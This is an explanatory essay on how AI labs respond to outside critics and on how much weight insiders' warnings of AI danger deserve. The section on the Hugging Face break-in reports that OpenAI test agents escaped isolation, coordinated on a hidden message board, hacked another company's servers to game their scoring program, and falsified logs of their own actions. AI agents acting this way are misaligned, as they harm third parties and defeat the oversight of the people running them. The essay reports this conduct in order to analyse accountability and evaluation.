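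Several of the bills lawmakers mentioned were already in progress. Cruz said he was working on one with Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, but Thune had told Reuters in July that he had been working on it "for quite a while". Bernie Sanders was already drafting his bill to pause AI development. Representative Lori Trahan had recently introduced hers to regulate advanced models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). So lawmakers mostly used the warning to promote plans they already had. In early December, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) described three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, including a revised version of Trahan's, none of which had become law.

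The clearest direct result was in city government, where Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, asked Coxon to testify at a hearing on 5 October. He confirmed that he planned to. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after Menin's office warned that they could receive subpoenas. The council was considering bills to give whistleblowers a share of the fines AI companies pay, to let people harmed by AI sue its developers, and to require outside checks on some systems before anyone uses them in the city.

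Anthropic acted on Amodei's first step. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that evaluators had begun working inside the company and that a White House accord had since recommended similar steps for the whole industry. He also proposed a law that would include risk assessments, outside audits and a speed limit on self-improving AI. Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

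Anthropic's share filing also warned investors of "existential risks to humanity", The Straits Times reported. After Coxon resigned, the investor Azeem Azhar had said that an honest Anthropic would list extinction among the risks in its prospectus. But the law requires companies to disclose serious risks in any case.

Neither lab adopted the temporary ban Coxon had suggested. OpenAI had started training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August, and in November Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

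## How do AI labs respond to critics from outside?

AI labs often agree with outside critics that AI could be dangerous, but arguments and petitions have rarely led them to do what those critics asked. Outsiders have had more success when they had legal power over a lab, or when the lab had something to gain from letting them in.

### Letters, a statement and a book

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a pause if the labs refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk.

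That April, Sam Altman told an audience at MIT that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". He also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so the company may have come close to doing what the letter asked without agreeing to it. Sundar Pichai of Google saw no effective way to pause without involving governments. No frontier lab announced a pause.

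The letter also asked labs to develop shared safety rules, audited by independent outside experts. This request drew much less attention than the call for a pause, but it is closer to what labs agreed to in 2026.

In October 2025 the same institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio signed, as did political opponents such as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign, though they had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, which required no action from them. Two weeks later Microsoft announced a new team to build what it called "humanist superintelligence".

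Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had made the fullest case for a ban that September in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow an AI through training and do not choose what it ends up wanting. They compare this to evolution, which shaped people to seek energy-rich food, yet people then invented sweeteners with no calories. Similarly, an AI trained to be helpful could end up wanting something that only resembled helpfulness during training, and a superintelligence could pursue it in ways that harm everyone. The book calls for an international ban that would put even small clusters of advanced chips under supervision.

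Dario Amodei addressed this kind of argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He accepted that AI systems might seek power, but he thought the claim that they inevitably would relied on hidden assumptions, especially that a model pursues one narrow goal. In his experience, models pick up a complicated mixture of humanlike traits from their training text. This is a serious objection to the book's certainty about catastrophe, but a weaker one to its proposed ban, because someone who thinks catastrophe is only fairly likely might still want a ban.

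Yudkowsky's earlier writing influenced the labs a great deal, though not in the way he wanted. In February 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", partly by getting people like the founders of OpenAI interested in it.

### The subpoenas of 2025

OpenAI responded much more forcefully to some nonprofits that were campaigning against its plans. In 2025 the company was trying to change its corporate structure, and Musk, one of its founders, was suing it. Encode, a nonprofit that wants more AI regulation, had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments and was also campaigning for SB 53, a California bill, now law, that protects some lab employees who warn of danger.

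Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*, reports that OpenAI served two subpoenas, one addressed to Encode and the other to its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. A sheriff's deputy arrived that August as Calvin was sitting down to dinner with his wife. According to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #15*, OpenAI wanted any documents about Musk's role in founding Encode and any communications with Musk or Mark Zuckerberg. Calvin said that none existed. He waited until SB 53 had passed to publicly accuse OpenAI of intimidation.

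Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied this. According to The Decoder, he said the subpoenas were part of the legal dispute with Musk, that Encode had taken Musk's side, and that OpenAI wanted to know about conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He also said that sending a deputy was standard procedure, and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 but only submitted comments on making it consistent with other standards.

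Kwon's explanation is more convincing for Encode, which had joined the case by filing a brief, than for the other groups. According to reports summarised by Particle News, at least seven nonprofits received subpoenas, and six of them had no involvement in the lawsuit. The Future of Life Institute said it had received one. A company may reasonably ask who pays for a campaign against it, especially when a rival is suing. But a small charity that is subpoenaed has to find a lawyer whatever the company's motive, and some of these groups reported that insurers had turned them down.

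Some OpenAI employees also questioned the tactic. Joshua Achiam, who led the company's work on mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

### Regulators and the White House

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can demand documents from a lab whether or not the lab agrees with its concerns. In October 2026 CBS News reported that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for records of safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

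The FTC was using its power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices. That power would cover a lab that misled its customers about a risk, but it might not cover one that described the same risk honestly and took it anyway.

On 3 December 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The agreement puts into practice the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start before they know exactly what to check. Breaking the accord is not illegal, but it would disappoint a government that could make such commitments law.

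### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had tried to keep the AI agents off the internet and isolated from one another, but they got around both restrictions. Over several days, hundreds of them broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's monitoring did not raise the alarm until 19 July, and its staff connected the two events the next day. Hugging Face could disclose the attack without OpenAI's permission because it had its own evidence.

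OpenAI then invited METR, the non-profit that tests AI models, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they found:

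- About 1,200 agents used an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.
- Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They looked for ways to fool the program that scored them, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked.
- Agents joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside their task.
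- Some experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions. About 7 percent of the records contained falsified entries, all of them small tests.

Not every agent joined the attack. OpenAI quotes one that declined, calling it "clearly unethical." This variety fits Amodei's picture of models with mixed motives, but several hundred agents still took part.

METR had recently set out what a proper investigation of such an incident would need, which The Decoder summarised. It got some of those things from OpenAI:

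| What METR wanted | What OpenAI provided |
| --- | --- |
| The ability to run every model involved | Access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but not to the internal model behind about 95 percent of the attacking agents. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use that model either |
| Complete records of what the agents did | About 1,300 records, including the agents' written reasoning, with small parts missing from most |
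| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for similar incidents | Nothing, because the origins of the behaviour in training were outside the agreed scope |

OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. That period left out the improvised message boards that agents had been using in training since May, and the attack on OpenAI's own systems that continued until 19 July. The investigators were not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans for preventing another incident.

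OpenAI itself disclosed the most embarrassing fact about its management. In late May, six weeks before the attack, an internal team had seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the board or understand its significance.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. By late August, when OpenAI and METR published their reports, some research was slowly resuming, but OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold. The company also strengthened the barriers around its test environments. It now requires automated monitoring of written reasoning whenever models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of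 the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to stop the activity. OpenAI estimated that its current monitoring would have caught the agents more than a day before they got into Hugging Face.

OpenAI is also changing its training to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping. This addresses one of the causes that METR identified, but OpenAI had also identified that cause in its own analysis.

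OpenAI attributes these changes to the incident and to the capabilities of its next model, not to METR. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says only that the outside assessment "informed its own analysis". METR had a more visible effect on which records OpenAI shared. On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 records that OpenAI had selected. After they noted in a draft that the records were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them about 1,000 more, which it found by a simple search for agents that had used the message board.

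### Inside the building

The incident also led labs to promise outsiders more access. In September, Amodei committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Altman matched that commitment. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also in early discussions with Hugging Face.

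OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* explains that their staff can use some unreleased models, training data and monitoring records. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within the agreed limits.

The assessors' access is valuable, but most employees have more. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the groups seem free to talk to employees. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors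 can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for such programmes, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

Employees are often the ones who know what to ask. If an assessor had been at OpenAI in May, a casual conversation with the team that saw the message board might have been more useful than a large set of records.

### The price of access

Unlike campaigners, who can publish whatever they like about a lab, evaluators have to agree to terms with it. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what it published. For the Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI could remove almost anything that was not already public. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, though METR's private report had more than 100, and it removed some details of how the main model was trained.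 METR said OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

Apollo's terms with OpenAI, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), show how an evaluator can limit a lab's control over what it publishes. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not a finding that merely looks bad, and Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal, so readers would know that something was missing but not what it was.

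Evaluators also depend on labs for practical support. METR takes no payment for these assessments, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models in the Hugging Face inquiry. It needed AI to read so many records in six days, so it used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5 percent of the attacking agents. The investigators found that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agents in the records. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but could not rule that out.

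Outside auditors' need to be invited back may be harder to deal with. Wijk and colleagues wrote in a footnote that they knew their report might discourage labs from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and that this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction. They stood by their conclusions. Few auditors are so candid, which makes the report more trustworthy, but the admission also gives readers a reason to doubt it because the concern affected how it was written.

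Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that accounting rules would disqualify an auditor with such ties. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but Gyges objects that a bank can't remove its supervisor, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

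Gyges is right about authority, and METR could not stop a lab from doing something dangerous, but it can still find things out. NPR reports that a METR assessment in November of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research led to calls for new regulation. Nathan Calvin, whom OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before, was among those calling for it. Evaluators and campaigners can help each other in this way, since a campaigner who needs no access to labs can draw conclusions that an evaluator might prefer to leave to others.

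Working closely with outside auditors also carries a risk for lab employees. One of the three researchers OpenAI fired in October had been METR's contact there, and Forlini reports that the three feared the company would use their dismissals to justify giving auditors less access.

### What outsiders can do that employees cannot

An employee usually sees one lab, while an evaluator can compare several. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to unpublished information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The report concluded that AI agents inside the labs could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which they run without the company's permission or control, but could not yet make them hard to stop. It expected such deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months. The Hugging Face incident did not quite match what METR had described,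 but it was close enough to make the assessment look prescient.

Outsiders also have less reason to defend a decision they did not make. Thiokol engineers had accepted some O-ring damage for years before they tried to stop the Challenger launch, while an evaluator who arrives after an incident has no such history to explain. That advantage probably shrinks the longer an evaluator stays, because someone who has worked on site for a year and made friends on the team may come to see the same things as normal.

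They can also report a failure without risking a salary or equity, although METR's footnote shows that they may have something else to lose.

### Persuasion or obligation?

Labs heard the case for slowing down in 2023 and kept going, which suggests that outsiders do not succeed mainly by persuading them. OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026, after its agents had attacked another company, and Amodei gave the same attack as one of his reasons for wanting to pace AI development. Outsiders' arguments may have helped them interpret the attack, but the arguments had not been enough before it happened.

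OpenAI's two promises about evaluators are a better test, because the company made both in the same month on nearly the same subject. Altman promised the public that evaluators would get employee-like access, and the company made an accord with the White House. When OpenAI announced its four assessors, it presented them as fulfilling the accord and, as Mowshowitz notes, did not mention Altman's stronger promise. Tomek Korbak, the dismissed researcher who had been METR's contact, called that promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI may still keep it, since this is only the first phase. So far, though, the company has acted on the promise it might have to explain to a government and postponed the one it owed only to its critics.

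A subpoena warning got labs to agree to attend New York's city council hearing, which is a plainer example of labs acting under obligation. Encode also had more success with legislators than with OpenAI, since SB 53 became law and labs must now follow it whether or not Encode convinced them.

Obligation only partly explains how labs respond to outsiders. OpenAI showed METR about 1,000 more records without being forced to, although refusing would have led to an awkward paragraph in a published report. Anthropic committed to outside evaluators more than two weeks before it signed the accord, and gave METR broader access than OpenAI did. Anthropic had commercial reasons to look trustworthy because it was preparing to sell shares to the public, but OpenAI's leaders also had reasons to do so after the events of that summer. The difference between the two companies suggests that what a lab's leaders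 already believe affects how much an outsider without legal power can get from them.

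## How much more should an insider's warning count?

People can resent a critic who is right, so the experiments on group criticism don't show how much weight a warning deserves. The weight should depend on how much more likely the critic is to give the warning if the danger is real than if it isn't. Insiders' warnings often deserve more weight because insiders know more and have more to lose from a false alarm, but belonging to the group adds nothing by itself.

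Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, turns this into a calculation. In its odds form, it is:

*odds after the warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio*

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 5 percent probability means odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the warning if there is a danger, divided by its probability if there is none.

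### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a listener thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a lab's next model is seriously dangerous. An outside campaigner who distrusts every new model and can't examine this one is nearly as likely to warn about a safe model as a dangerous one. Most employees would keep quiet about a dangerous model to protect their jobs, but hardly any would risk their jobs by warning about a safe one.

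| Who warns | Chance of warning if the model is dangerous | Chance of warning if it is safe | Likelihood ratio | Listener's belief afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Campaigner | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.25 | 6% |
| Employee | 0.10 | 0.01 | 10 | 34% |

The employee's warning raises the odds of a real danger from 1:19 to 10:19, which is a probability of 10/29, or about 34 percent. The employee is much less likely than the campaigner to speak up about a real danger, but the size of the increase depends on the ratio between the two columns.

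The result depends heavily on the employee's false-alarm rate. If it were 0.05 instead of 0.01, the likelihood ratio would fall to 2 and the listener should end up at about 10 percent. Nobody has measured these rates at an AI lab, and the false-alarm rate could be high at a lab that attracts people who already fear AI.

An outsider can also have a high likelihood ratio. Suppose a third-party evaluator would warn about 80 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones. Its warning should raise the listener's belief to about 30 percent, nearly as much as the employee's would.

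### One warning from a thousand employees

The 34 percent figure is right only if the listener picks an employee in advance and that person turns out to be worried. In practice, listeners hear from whoever comes forward. Suppose the lab has 1,000 employees who reach their views independently, with the same two rates as before. If the model is dangerous, at least one of them will almost certainly warn. The same is true if it is safe, because the chance that all 1,000 stay quiet is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. A listener who learns only that somebody at the lab has warned should therefore still put the probability of danger at 5 percent.

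The number of warnings is far more informative. On average, 100 employees would warn about a dangerous model and 10 about a safe one. About 40 warnings would be equally likely in either case, and fewer would be evidence that the model is safe. Each further warning multiplies the odds of danger by 11, so a listener should be virtually certain of danger by the 45th.

No real count of warnings justifies that much confidence, because employees don't make up their minds independently. Many of them may have read the same internal test report. Suppose such a report would be alarming with probability 0.8 if the model is dangerous and 0.2 if it is safe. An alarming report then has a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises the listener's probability that the model is dangerous from 5 percent to about 17 percent. If a hundred employees warn only because they read that report, the listener should stay at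 about 17 percent.

Social pressure also makes the number of signatures weaker evidence. If a tenth of the staff would sign any warning their friends had signed, the two rates become 0.19 and 0.109, and the likelihood ratio for each name drops from 10 to less than 2. For the same reason, later speakers add less evidence than earlier ones in a cascade like the one that may have followed Jacob Coxon's resignation.

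If fear of dismissal cut both rates to a tenth, the ratio would stay at 10, but the expected number of warnings would fall to 10 if there is danger and 1 if there isn't. Ten warnings would then be strong evidence of danger, while a listener who assumed that staff felt free to speak would find them reassuring. So when a lab punishes critics, its insiders' warnings become both rarer and harder to interpret.

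A survey of a defined group is better than a count of volunteers because it also records the people who aren't worried. The 2023 survey that Scientific American criticised started with a list of people who had published at leading conferences, which reduced the selection problem, but too few of them replied to remove it. Lab staff could answer a similar survey anonymously, and a high response rate would make the result better evidence than another open letter.

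### Warnings against interest

Someone who loses by raising an alarm is less likely to raise a false one, and people seem to understand this. In an experiment published in 1966, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and colleagues found that a criminal could be very persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement, according to a textbook chapter on persuasion in Rozenberg Quarterly.

*Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes a more detailed experiment that Wood ran with Alice Eagly and Shelly Chaiken. Participants read about a small town whose main company was polluting a river. The company could change its waste disposal at once and risk financial trouble, or change it gradually and risk ruining the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of protecting the river. Some participants learned that he had past ties to industry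 or to environmental groups, and some learned whether he was speaking to company workers or to environmentalists and people who depended on tourism.

The lawyer was less persuasive when his background or his audience made the speech predictable. When he was telling an audience what it wanted to hear, participants thought he was insincere, which the researchers called a reporting bias. When he had environmental ties, they thought he was sincere but had a slanted view of the facts, which the researchers called a knowledge bias.

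Coxon's lost equity is good evidence that he meant what he said, but it doesn't show that he was right. Someone who spent years among worried colleagues may have a knowledge bias no matter how much they gave up to speak out.

Wood lists several other experiments in which speakers gained credibility by taking an unexpected position, but she notes that the effect did not always appear. In one case, a speaker who took the expected side lost a little credibility but was as persuasive as a speaker listeners knew nothing about. She also argues that the effect might fail when a message is very far from what listeners believe, because they won't accept that the facts could explain it. Many people would find a warning of human extinction about as far from their beliefs as a message can be.

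Recent experiments on AI have mostly compared sources with nothing to lose by speaking. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans good or bad news about AI's effect on the environment, from either a scientist or a journalist. On a scale from −100 to 100, bad news lowered people's view of AI's environmental impact by 28 points when it came from the scientist and 30 when it came from the journalist. Of the many outcomes measured, the source made a reliable difference only to whether people wanted a fridge with AI in it. However, the journalist was reporting what scientists had found, so both versions relied on scientific authority.

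*Data for Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment that addresses the question more directly. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults saw a mock social media post about an AI risk from one of six sources, including scientists, governments and AI companies. Participants rated how credible the information was and how much they feared AI. Zhang has released the raw data, which other researchers could use to check whether people find a warning more credible when it comes from a company in the AI industry.

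Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) gives some evidence about famous insiders. Engagious, a firm developing messages in favour of AI safety rules, ran focus groups in July and August. Its first script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The second script replaced these warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and people found catastrophic risks much more plausible. The firm also changed other parts of the script and did not assign people to scripts at random, so this is only suggestive. A stronger response to the break-in would still make sense, because it was a real event and the company leaders' warnings could have been marketing.

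### Are lab leaders' warnings marketing?

If Amodei would call AI dangerous whether or not it was, his warning would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and listeners should ignore it. The warning would be evidence that AI is safe only if he were more likely to warn about a harmless technology than a dangerous one. Proving that a warning is marketing therefore removes one reason to believe in the danger but doesn't weaken any others.

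In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker and David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, criticised Amodei on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Kahn (2026) reports the exchange in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* Sacks accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, in which a company gets the government to adopt rules that suit it. On this theory, Anthropic uses fear to get strict rules that only it can easily follow and that would shut out start-ups and open models. Baker said he had heard from several people that Amodei expected Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense".

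Baker also blamed Amodei for turning the public against AI. Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican from Ohio, made a similar complaint that October, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares. In a letter quoted by Stan (2026) in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*, he accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" and asked how Anthropic could invite Americans to invest their savings while "warning those same Americans that your product could ultimately lead to their extinction".

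These complaints are hard to reconcile. Baker and Moreno thought the warnings hurt AI companies or people's confidence in the technology, which good marketing would not do. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, apparently agreed about the effect. Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*, reports that Lehane had asked industry leaders in April to tone down their rhetoric. Sacks could reply that warnings may hurt the industry and still help the company best placed to live with regulation. Warnings could also put off voters while impressing investors, who may hear mainly that the product is powerful.

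Amodei replied to Baker on X that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies, itself included, and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it has favoured exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets, or apply only to the most advanced models. He did not think warnings were the main cause of the public's hostility, which he called "a crisis of trust". He thought the fairest criticism was that AI companies "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026) adds that he endorsed a central regulator modelled on FINRA, the American securities industry's self-regulator for brokers.

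The exemptions are a good answer to the charge that Anthropic wants to crush start-ups. They are a weaker answer when it comes to its largest rivals, OpenAI and Google, which are far too big to be exempt and would pay more than Anthropic to comply with a rule it already follows. Kahn thinks Sacks exaggerates how much regulation stifles competition, and points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though they must all follow food safety rules that probably favour big chains a little.

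Companies usually have more to gain from playing a danger down. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* compares AI firms with tobacco companies, which spent decades producing research to cast doubt on the harm from smoking. A cigarette maker would never have advertised its product as deadly. But a claim that an AI could overpower humanity also makes the AI sound very capable, and the risk of lung cancer did nothing similar for cigarettes. So a lab's warning is more convincing when it makes the lab look careless or the product look faulty, as OpenAI's disclosure about the message board that its leaders had missed did.

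In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found no evidence that talk of extinction had caused the boom in AI investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they thought the success of ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry about extinction. They may be too quick to dismiss the idea that such warnings attract investment, since Altman credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was warning about superintelligence, with getting the founders of OpenAI interested in building it. Uuk also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence.

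### Telling sincerity from advantage

A sincere leader and a cynical one would both give speeches about danger, so more speeches don't help distinguish them. Their private lobbying might, which is why there was such an argument in October 2026 when Politico published a leaked draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to members of Congress.

In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) wrote that Anthropic's draft AI bill looked like business interests "winning out over its purported safety concerns". He considered the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already in Congress, and thought it might even make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. In *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, Gold (2026) describes Anthropic as on the defensive after years as the lab that people associated with safety.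 Anthropic promised within days to revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said the draft put the company's published proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some of what the company wanted. He said some of Amodei's ideas about pacing were so new that staff were still working out whether they could become policy. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that when a company circulates a bill, people understand it to be asking for what is in the bill.

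Amodei conceded more in a December post, which the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) carries in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He admitted that the draft should not have looked like a complete bill and that its provisions for overriding state laws were too broad. He denied that Anthropic had given up on strict regulation and said it had long pursued the toughest rules that seemed politically achievable. He also promised to support the five measures in his November essay on pacing, including powers to delay the release of a model that poses a serious risk.

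The leaked draft counts against Sacks's theory, under which Anthropic should have been asking for rules too strict for anyone else to follow. It fits both the more ordinary suspicion that the company wants light rules for itself and Amodei's account of a pragmatist asking for what Congress might pass. His December promises will help distinguish these explanations, since anyone can check whether Anthropic lobbies for the five measures when a real bill contains them. That test may not come soon, because Amodei's proposals had met a chilly reception outside the company, as Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

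Some other evidence would help too:

- Internal messages, which a court or regulator could demand, would show whether leaders express the same fears in private.
- A concern that came before the money is more likely to be sincere. Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, five years before he helped found Anthropic, although that paper barely mentioned extreme risks.
- A company that holds back a profitable model because of its own warnings pays for them. One that sells the model anyway may be cynical, or may believe that a less careful rival would take its place.
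- Support for a rule that would hurt the company more than its rivals is hard to explain as a search for advantage.

A leader's motives also matter more for judging the proposed remedy than for judging the danger. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to write the rules. Someone can accept everything Amodei says about the risk and still want someone else to draft the law.

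### What outsiders gain

Outside critics have interests too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who are among the most influential donors to the AI safety movement, invested early in Anthropic. An organisation they fund could therefore be campaigning for rules that would benefit a company its donors invested in. That does not show that either donor gives for this reason, and a ban on superintelligence would presumably hurt Anthropic's investors badly.

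The people who make this accusation also have interests. According to the same article, political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump call safety campaigners "doomers" and accuse them of promoting regulation to favour Anthropic. Baker worried that public hostility made business difficult for AI companies. If an interest in the outcome disqualified a speaker, almost nobody could take part in the argument.

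Reputation can matter as much as money. Yudkowsky has been warning about superintelligence for more than twenty years and has a bestselling book to defend, so it would be painful for him to decide that he was wrong. Yann LeCun, who dismisses the danger, has started a company on the premise that today's language models are a dead end. Both men may be sincere, but a listener could have predicted what each would say this year, so their statements are weak evidence. Listeners learn more when someone changes sides, as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did.

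Academics seem more neutral, and the public treats them that way. A poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that university researchers were among the sources Americans trusted on AI safety, while one in five people trusted nobody. The institute has an interest in how such polls turn out. But academics also compete for grants and attention, and a frightening paper may bring more of both than a reassuring one.

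### Checking the argument

A source's credibility should matter much less once the listener can examine the evidence. If an engineer reproduces a test in which a model hides its intentions, it makes little difference whether an employee or a protester first reported the result, because treating the reporter's credibility as further evidence would mostly count the same test twice.

Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, found that people shift their attention in this way when they have a reason to. Students who expected to discuss a topic later changed their opinions more after reading six arguments than after reading two, and it made no difference whether they liked the speaker. Students who expected to discuss something else were swayed more by a likable speaker. A legislator who has to vote on an AI bill has, or should have, a similar reason to the first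 group's for focusing on the arguments.

Insiders can also be wrong about matters they know well. Arthur Samuel understood his checkers program better than anyone, yet in his reply to Norbert Wiener he missed the point that a machine can do harm by following its instructions exactly. Roger Boisjoly was right about the O-rings, but his best evidence was in flight records that anyone at NASA could have graphed. Officials who spent the evening before the Challenger launch judging how sure he was would have done better to ask for data on every flight.

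Expertise covers only part of most warnings. The preprint *Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Why We Should Pay Attention* points out that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI have all said the risk of extinction may be far from negligible. Their statements are a reason to investigate the risk, but their inside knowledge concerns what current models do and how fast they are improving. It gives them much less insight into how a far more capable machine would behave, or whether governments could enforce a pause.

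A listener can therefore split a warning into parts and rely on who gave it only where there is no better evidence. If an insider says that a model escaped its test environment, or that the lab has no workable plan for superintelligence, the listener should ask the lab for the records or the plan. If the lab refuses both requests, the listener has to judge the people involved, and should treat the resulting belief as tentative because equally distinguished insiders disagree.
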